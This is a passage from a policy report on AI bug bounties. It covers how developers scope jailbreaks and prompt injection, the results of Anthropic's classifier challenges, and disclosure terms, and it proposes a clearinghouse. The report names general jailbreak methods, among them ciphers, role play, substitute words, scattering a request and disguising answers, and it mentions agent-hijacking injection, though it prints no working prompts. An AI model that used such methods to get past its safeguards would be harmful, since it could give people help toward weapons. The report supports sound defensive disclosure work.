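Microsoft (2025) also widened its scope for ordinary flaws in December, when it brought all its online services into its bounties by default, including new ones from the day they launch. Under its Copilot rules of May 2026, Microsoft does not normally reward prompt injection unless it affects the security of someone other than the attacker. A jailbreak in the attacker's own session would usually not qualify. In its severity guidelines, Microsoft also assesses content problems separately from security flaws.

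Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks. The table relies on their account for both companies. They do not discuss how either company treats prompt injection.

| Company | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Conventional security flaws | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Out of scope in the public Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | In scope if it hijacks another user's agent, causes harm and works at least 50% of the time (March 2026) | In scope, with basic rewards of up to $100,000 (November 2026) | OpenAI; Help Net Security |
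| Google | Out of scope (October 2025) | Out of scope in itself; attacks that alter a victim's account or leak data are in scope (October 2025) | In scope for AI products, with rewards of up to $20,000 (October 2025) | SecurityWeek |
| Microsoft | Normally no reward if only the attacker is affected (May 2026) | Normally rewarded only if it affects other users' security (May 2026) | All online services in scope by default (December 2025) | Microsoft; Microsoft |
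| Meta | Out of scope (August 2026) | Not discussed | In scope (August 2026) | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| SpaceXAI | Out of scope; the company gives an email address for model issues (August 2026) | Not discussed | In scope (August 2026) | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

Microsoft asks people who find flaws in an OpenAI model to report them to OpenAI, but OpenAI's public bounties do not cover jailbreaks either.

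### Whether a jailbreak is a bug that engineers can fix

OpenAI originally objected that model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Repair experiments partly support this. In Rainbow Teaming, for example, a new search still found prompts that worked on the repaired model.

Like jailbreaks, prompt injection has no discrete fix. It exploits a model's general tendency to follow instructions in whatever it reads, and blocking one planted sentence does not remove that tendency. OpenAI still pays for reports of it, so the lack of a discrete fix cannot fully explain why jailbreaks are out of scope. Google has also paid for problems with no single fix. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered risks that are "often inherent to product features", where the company keeps the feature and adds protection against large-scale misuse.

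Classifiers have weakened the objection further, because engineers can train a new one without changing the model. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 after the Amazon report, and the new classifier addressed that specific report even though it left other jailbreaks untouched.

Google objects that fixing content problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, but their article gives no figures for how well these methods work on a commercial product. They also have a stake in the question, since Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has tried to report jailbreaks himself.

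Google is right that making a model resistant in general takes long research, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that developers can often block a reported technique much sooner. OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 supports both points, since its engineers blocked one powerful jailbreak before launch while AISI went on finding new ones. The quicker fix is enough for a bounty, but a developer that rushed to block every reported jailbreak could end up blocking more and more harmless requests.

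Microsoft already has a rule for flaws that take a long time to fix. It does not normally reward reports in a category while it investigates a broad solution. A jailbreak bounty could do the same, closing a category during the investigation and reopening it afterwards. Researchers would temporarily lose the chance of a reward, but they would know which techniques the company was working on.

### Harm, duplicates and answers found elsewhere

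Google also objected that a jailbreak usually affects only the attacker's own session, which makes its effect on users hard to assess. If someone exploits the library's loans page, staff can identify the victims and what the attacker learned about them. After a jailbreak, the user has the answer they wanted, and any victims are probably people who have never used the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. Under a rule based on harm to other users, such a session would not count as harmful.

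Judging the harm a jailbreak could cause outside the session is expensive because it may take a biologist or a weapons specialist to tell whether an answer would work. The severity scales that Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum proposed in 2026 are still drafts. Microsoft (2024) held that a jailbreak's severity depends on which safeguard it gets past, which suggests that staff could sort the reports first. They could dismiss a chatbot's rude joke themselves and send only the reports about weapons or cyberattacks to specialists. The difficulty of judging harm is therefore a better reason to narrow a bounty's scope than to exclude every jailbreak.

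The number of possible reports is a more serious obstacle. Google suggested that a model might have infinitely many jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested random combinations of 67 building blocks, and about 6% were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. If that rate holds for the whole pool of more than 100 million combinations, more than six million of them are universal jailbreaks. No company could pay for each one, and doing so would make little sense because they all reuse the same building blocks.

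Anyone running a bounty that pays the first person to report a flaw must be able to recognise duplicates. Suppose one reader reports getting the murderer's name backwards, and another reports getting it in a simple cipher. The second report looks new if the library has blocked only reversed names, but looks like a duplicate if it has blocked all disguised text. The library could repair the first flaw, then test the second prompt and pay only if it still worked. The second reader's reward would then depend on how broad a repair the engineers chose, which the reader cannot control or easily check.

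Large numbers of poor reports are also a problem for conventional bounties. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long, because researchers use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting new reports of product flaws in its bounty for open-source software, saying that automated submissions had risen sharply and the vast majority were invalid (Help Net Security, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). The open-source project curl had ended its bounty in January for similar reasons.

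These cases support the companies' worry, since reporting a jailbreak takes even less skill than reporting a software flaw: anyone can paste a chatbot's answer into a form. But Google paused only one part of one programme and kept its others open, and OpenAI raised its rewards and added a bonus for reports with a reliable demonstration. A jailbreak bounty could likewise require evidence that a method works on many dangerous requests, which would rule out most casual submissions. OpenAI's private biology programme already focuses on universal jailbreaks, though it may pay smaller rewards for partial successes.

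Google's 2023 rules also excluded harmful answers that people could already find online, and software flaws that existing tools could already detect. OpenAI similarly excludes jailbreaks that return information "easily findable via search engines". This exclusion is sensible for a single answer. Anthropic made much the same argument about Amazon's finding.

The fact that some answers are already online does not justify excluding universal jailbreaks, which could help a novice through a whole project. Even if each fact is somewhere online, finding the right ones and fitting them together takes expertise that the novice lacks and a capable model can supply. Reviewers can reject reports whose answers are already available, but they have to read each report first.

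Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of legal liability is one motive for the exclusions, though the companies have not said so. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone sue it for negligence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, and later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that liability matters to OpenAI, but it is not evidence that any company excluded jailbreaks for that reason. Ignoring a report also carries a legal risk, since the person who sent it can later prove that the company was warned.

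### What goes unreported

Nobody knows how many jailbreaks go unreported, but the rewards give skilled people a reason to look for other flaws. A researcher could spend a month looking for an account takeover that might earn $51,577 from OpenAI, or for a jailbreak that its public programmes will not pay for. Someone who has found a jailbreak can keep it secret, publish it, or sell it. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer the black market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish on X, where the developer and potential attackers see the method at the same time.

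The scope rules also favour some kinds of research over others. Because Google and Microsoft pay for attacks that affect other users, a researcher who discovers a new way to manipulate a model has a reason to turn it into an attack on somebody's agent or account. This produces useful findings about prompt injection but leaves less effort for methods that only get dangerous answers for the person asking, which are the ones that matter when someone wants help making a weapon.

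According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Their models were also the two that resisted FAR.AI's fixed attacks, but this doesn't show that the reporting routes were the reason. The comparison covers only four models, and a company that invests heavily in safeguards may also be more willing to pay people to test them. Google's and SpaceXAI's public bounties would not have paid for any of the hundreds of universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found on their models.

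Google sends people who find jailbreaks to the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that these buttons capture details that Google's safety teams need to diagnose a problem, such as the model version and the user's context. This helps because missing details were one reason Google struggled to reproduce reports in the first year. The buttons suit someone who gets one bad answer and wants to report it.

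Feedback buttons and forms are much less useful for reporting a jailbreak method than for flagging a single answer. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the "thumbs-down" button, they could label an answer as offensive, unsafe or a harmful action, but could not explain the technique that produced it. Google did not acknowledge the report or offer a way to track it. On a second form, for illegal content, Google asked why the material was unlawful in the user's country and warned that it might take no action. Someone with a universal jailbreak that worked on 72 requests could flag the 72 answers separately, but would have to hope a reviewer noticed that the same method had produced them.

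Researchers can describe a whole jailbreak method in a report to SpaceXAI's email address, but they may get no reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed it a report of a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report without telling him, but he had no way to find out whether the jailbreak was still dangerous.

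## Programmes that accept jailbreaks, and how other findings get reported

In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the bug bounties of seven developers and found that only Anthropic offered a reward for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI opened a similar bounty that July. Both companies now run ongoing programmes for biology jailbreaks, and Anthropic also accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks but doesn't pay for them.

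### What Anthropic and OpenAI accept

In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A second round in May 2025, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, raised the limit to $25,000. Both rounds tested unreleased safeguards. The current programme, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), pays up to $35,000 and covers safeguards already in use.

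In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to get the answers with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same rewards a month later. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for GPT-5.5 into a continuing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The table compares the current programmes.

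| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Latest model with its live classifiers | GPT-5.6 (also GPT-5.5 until 27 July 2026) | Claude Fable 5 |
| Who may enter | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Anyone |
| What counts | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a confidential set of questions | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge | A jailbreak that gets past the cybersecurity safeguards |
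| Reward | Up to $35,000 | $50,000, with smaller awards possible for partial success | None |
| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | NDA | No NDA; the finder agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic |
| Source | Anthropic | OpenAI | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) accepted only jailbreaks in which one prompt, entered in a new chat, got answers to all five questions without setting off moderation. The chat had to be in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It is easier to get answers to five questions than to the ten required in 2025. A jailbreak with an independent 90% chance of success on each question would get answers to all five 59% of the time, but to all ten only 35% of the time. The one-prompt rule seems to exclude the long conversations that skilled human testers have often relied on.

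When OpenAI doubled the reward, it did not say whether anyone had won the earlier one. A company might pay more because nobody is finding jailbreaks, or because a jailbreak of a more capable model would do more damage, so the increase alone is not evidence that the safeguards are strong.

Anthropic started its cybersecurity programme in July 2026, when Fable 5 returned after the government-ordered suspension. Quartz (2026) reported it as part of the company's response to the episode. Anthropic published examples of what the model's classifiers should and should not block, so people can estimate how much a finding matters before they submit it. Anthropic always aims to block certain uses, including ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. It also aims to block writing exploits and discovering vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, although security professionals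 do such work every day. The classifiers should allow debugging and fixing known flaws. A trick that makes Claude reveal its standing instructions does not count as a finding, since Anthropic publishes them.

By contrast, Anthropic grades biology reports against an internal rubric and pays at its sole discretion. Applicants must therefore agree to confidentiality before they know how the company will judge their work. Anthropic has a reason to keep the rubric private, since a detailed list of what a good answer about a biological weapon contains could help an attacker.

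### Programmes run by other organisations

0DIN, the bounty programme that Mozilla started, offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets restricted content out of a model, according to its *Program Scope*. It pays $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, so it treats most jailbreaks as minor by comparison. It also pays $2,500 for an "interpreter jailbreak", its term for escaping the restricted environment in which a model runs code, which is closer to an ordinary security flaw.

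0DIN's advantage is the range of models for which it buys jailbreaks. In mid-2026, its list included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and Grok 4.2, all from companies whose own bounties exclude jailbreaks. 0DIN does not pay for some jailbreaks, such as those that get Claude or Grok to discuss illicit substances. Anthropic may pay up to 35 times as much as 0DIN for a universal biology jailbreak for Claude.

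Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for several leading developers, runs contests on a platform called the Arena. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the public Arena lets anyone attack models that have their safeguards on. The company also runs private arenas for developers, where vetted participants sign NDAs and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

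Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants could jailbreak every developer's models when the Arena opened in September 2024. Some Chinese open-source models took only minutes to jailbreak. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever attackers usually succeeded within about a day. He says models have since become much more robust. Fredrikson sells testing, and his account relies on memory rather than measurements under fixed conditions.

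In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a $300,000 contest, its largest yet, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The contest is for prompt injections that hijack AI agents, not for jailbreaks. OpenAI's bounty increase in November was for ordinary security flaws, also not for jailbreaks, with bonuses for people who test newly launched features, according to Help Net Security.

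Attacks on agents take more technical skill than attacks on chatbots, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The original Arena's top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, partly to keep such people involved. If Fredrikson is right about the shortage, Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for a small group of testers, and an unattractive contract could drive away some of the best.

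### A vetted group and an open crowd

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from two tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, automated filters that screen prompts and answers. It chose the participants for the first test and opened the second to anyone.

For the first test, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active because they sent at least 15 queries and encountered the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, these participants, who knew how the defence was built, tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

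The grader compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it contained at least half as much of the expected detail as those did, and the reward grew with the number of answers that passed. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all of their reports. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question, and four succeeded on the hardest.

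One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a deployment fault that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count it, because the classifier had worked. A real attacker would not have cared which part failed, so the finding of no universal jailbreak applies better to the classifiers than to the system that participants attacked.

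Participants also learned to score well with the grader without getting much useful help. Some reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, and others asked for very long answers, which earned points for length. Sharma and colleagues therefore think that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than those of an unguarded model. The payment rule may also have hidden stronger attacks, because testers had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed with half the detail.

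Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks. He argued that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues' answer is that a weapons project has many steps. In a simplified calculation, they assumed an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting ten in a row is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, though an expert would need fewer answers.

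The second test ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. Another was borderline, because the entrant had to feed the model parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions.

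| | Vetted group | Open challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one resubmission after grading | Automated grading throughout |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |
| Total payments | $95,000 | $55,000 |

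Too much changed between the two tests to conclude that an open crowd finds what experts miss. The first group faced a prototype so cautious that it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. By the second test, Anthropic had developed a version that refused far fewer harmless requests. The second group also had fewer questions to clear and got quicker feedback.

The difference could also be due to chance. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the open challenge, 4,720 hours of testing would still produce none about 28% of the time. The 4,720 figure is also uncertain. The researchers estimated it from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

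The winning entrants seem to have used kinds of attack that the first group had also tried. The most successful approaches in the open challenge included ciphers, role play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection. Participants in the first test had tried encoded text, role play, and prompt injection. Red-teamers can therefore try the right kind of attack and still miss the version that works.

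Anthropic lists two ways the open challenge was easier than a real attack. The automated grader told participants whether an answer contained enough detail, which a criminal could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and repair weaknesses as they appeared. The grader wrongly refused to grade about 10% of submissions for the fourth question, though Anthropic calculates that regrading would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions.

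The testing was cheap for the developer. Payments came to about $20 per hour of effort in the first test and $15 in the second. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, hosted both tests. It reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that four teams shared all the money paid in the second, the open challenge, so nearly everyone who took part was unpaid.

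### How the classifiers have changed since

In Anthropic's later testing, participants found 13 serious jailbreaks in the older design. Cunningham and colleagues define these as methods that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Some methods scattered a request through harmless-looking material, and others disguised the answer.

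Such disguises can make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The size of the gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could design a third attack that weakens the model even less.

They rebuilt the system in stages, first having it judge each answer together with its prompt, then adding screening that needs less compute. The table shows each version's results, with compute given relative to the older design.

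| Version | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
| Prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% |

Cost fell dramatically, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the last row suggests. Participants attacked the production version far less than the older design. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none and about a 32% chance of no universal jailbreak. The new version may well be stronger, but these counts alone cannot establish that.

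Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks in the two-stage screening version, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty measures what its participants can do for the money on offer, and better-equipped attackers can do more. Participants also found no universal jailbreaks in the production version after an estimated 1,736 hours, but this doesn't show whether those experts could.

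### Reporting a jailbreak without an invitation

Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak outside these programmes may have broken the developer's rules by looking for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers' usage policies forbid people to probe models for harmful output. An account that sends 50 questions about nerve agents to test a method looks much like one whose owner wants the answers. Acceptance into a bounty programme therefore gives a researcher permission to test as well as a chance of payment.

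In ordinary computer security, companies often offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow published rules. Because many security programmes exclude jailbreaks, a jailbreaker cannot be sure that the promise applies. For example, HackerOne's record of a disclosure programme that Anthropic has since closed marks general safe harbour as present but leaves a separate field for "AI safe harbor" empty. The blank might mean that Anthropic gave no such protection, or only that nobody filled in the field.

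A report may also go unanswered, as Barton-Cooper found with SpaceXAI. He and Gleave have needed personal contacts to get findings to the right teams. But even Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, finds that developers dispute the severity of its reports and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Independent researchers have less influence and usually no contacts.

The biology bounties restrict what finders can disclose. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 terms restricted disclosure of all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these terms do not clearly allow a finder to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. This matters because prompts developed against one model often work on others.

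Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, by contrast, asks anyone who finds an ordinary security flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each company. Anthropic's cybersecurity jailbreak programme also lets finders tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute that programme's openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the government's action against Fable 5, rather than to any difference in risk. They may be right about the pressure, but biological risks also differ, because defenders can often patch software once they know about a flaw, whereas nobody can protect people from a new pathogen as quickly.

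Confidentiality terms may also drive testers away. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their reports. One wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few forum comments are not enough to estimate how many skilled people stayed out, and the companies have not published figures on this.

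### How much a finder should keep secret

The case for secrecy is strongest when a jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. Publishing a working method before the developer repairs its safeguards would give every reader the same access as the person who found it. Publishing after a repair can still be dangerous, because the repair may block that attack but miss close variants, other companies' models may remain vulnerable, and nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model.

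Publishing a jailbreak also has fewer benefits than publishing a flaw in ordinary software. Users who learn of a flaw in a web browser can update the browser or stop using it, but the potential victims of a biological attack can't use the details of a jailbreak to protect themselves.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. In computer security, such an embargo traditionally lasts a few months. They would also let whoever finds a problem tell governments and other affected developers.

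Their proposal separates information that could help an attacker from information that mainly affects a company's reputation. The public could learn that a universal jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long it took to fix, without learning how to reproduce it. Anthropic has itself disclosed more than this. Cunningham and colleagues described two classes of attack that had defeated the older classifiers, and gave simplified examples. If a company can safely publish such an account, it is hard to argue that an outside finder never could.

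A fixed disclosure deadline works less well when the developer has no fix. If a biology jailbreak still worked at the deadline, publishing even a general description could help attackers find it. A safer rule would be to warn governments and other developers at the deadline, but withhold any description of the technique until the fix was ready. The developer would still be under pressure to fix the weakness, because officials would know about it.

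Developers could settle the legal question sooner by stating that their safe harbour covers jailbreak testing within certain limits. For example, they could require researchers to use their own accounts, stop once they have demonstrated the method, and keep the harmful answers private. The safe harbour would then not protect someone who published a weapon recipe as research. Developers would still have to tell honest testers from attackers who claimed to be testing, so they might ask researchers to register first.

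### A shared clearinghouse

Even with better terms, a finder would still have to approach every developer separately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would handle a report as follows:

1. A researcher whose identity the clearinghouse has checked submits the jailbreak, at any time of year.

2. The clearinghouse grades it against a common rubric, with specialists to judge whether dangerous answers would work.

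3. It notifies all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets a limited embargo.

4. After the embargo, it pays the researcher from a fund to which developers contribute, helps with publication and adds the case to public statistics on severity and repair times.

With such a body, one report would reach every vulnerable company, and a developer could no longer be the only judge of its own model's failures. The statistics would also show whether repairs were getting faster. Until it exists, developers can share findings through the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use this arrangement.

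A clearinghouse would create its own risks. Its collection of working jailbreaks for many models would attract thieves, and each additional person or organisation that received a report could leak it. The clearinghouse could reduce these risks by deleting harmful answers after grading and sending each developer only the details needed for a repair. Its independence would also depend on its funding, since a developer that disliked its grades could threaten to stop paying.

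Barton-Cooper and Gleave take their model from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States. Since 1988, it has accepted reports of software flaws, coordinated repairs among affected companies and published advisories afterwards, so no single company can keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. A researcher whose emails to a developer go unanswered can now take the finding to an established coordinator. But the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part, so a company that ignores reports sent to it directly could ignore these too.
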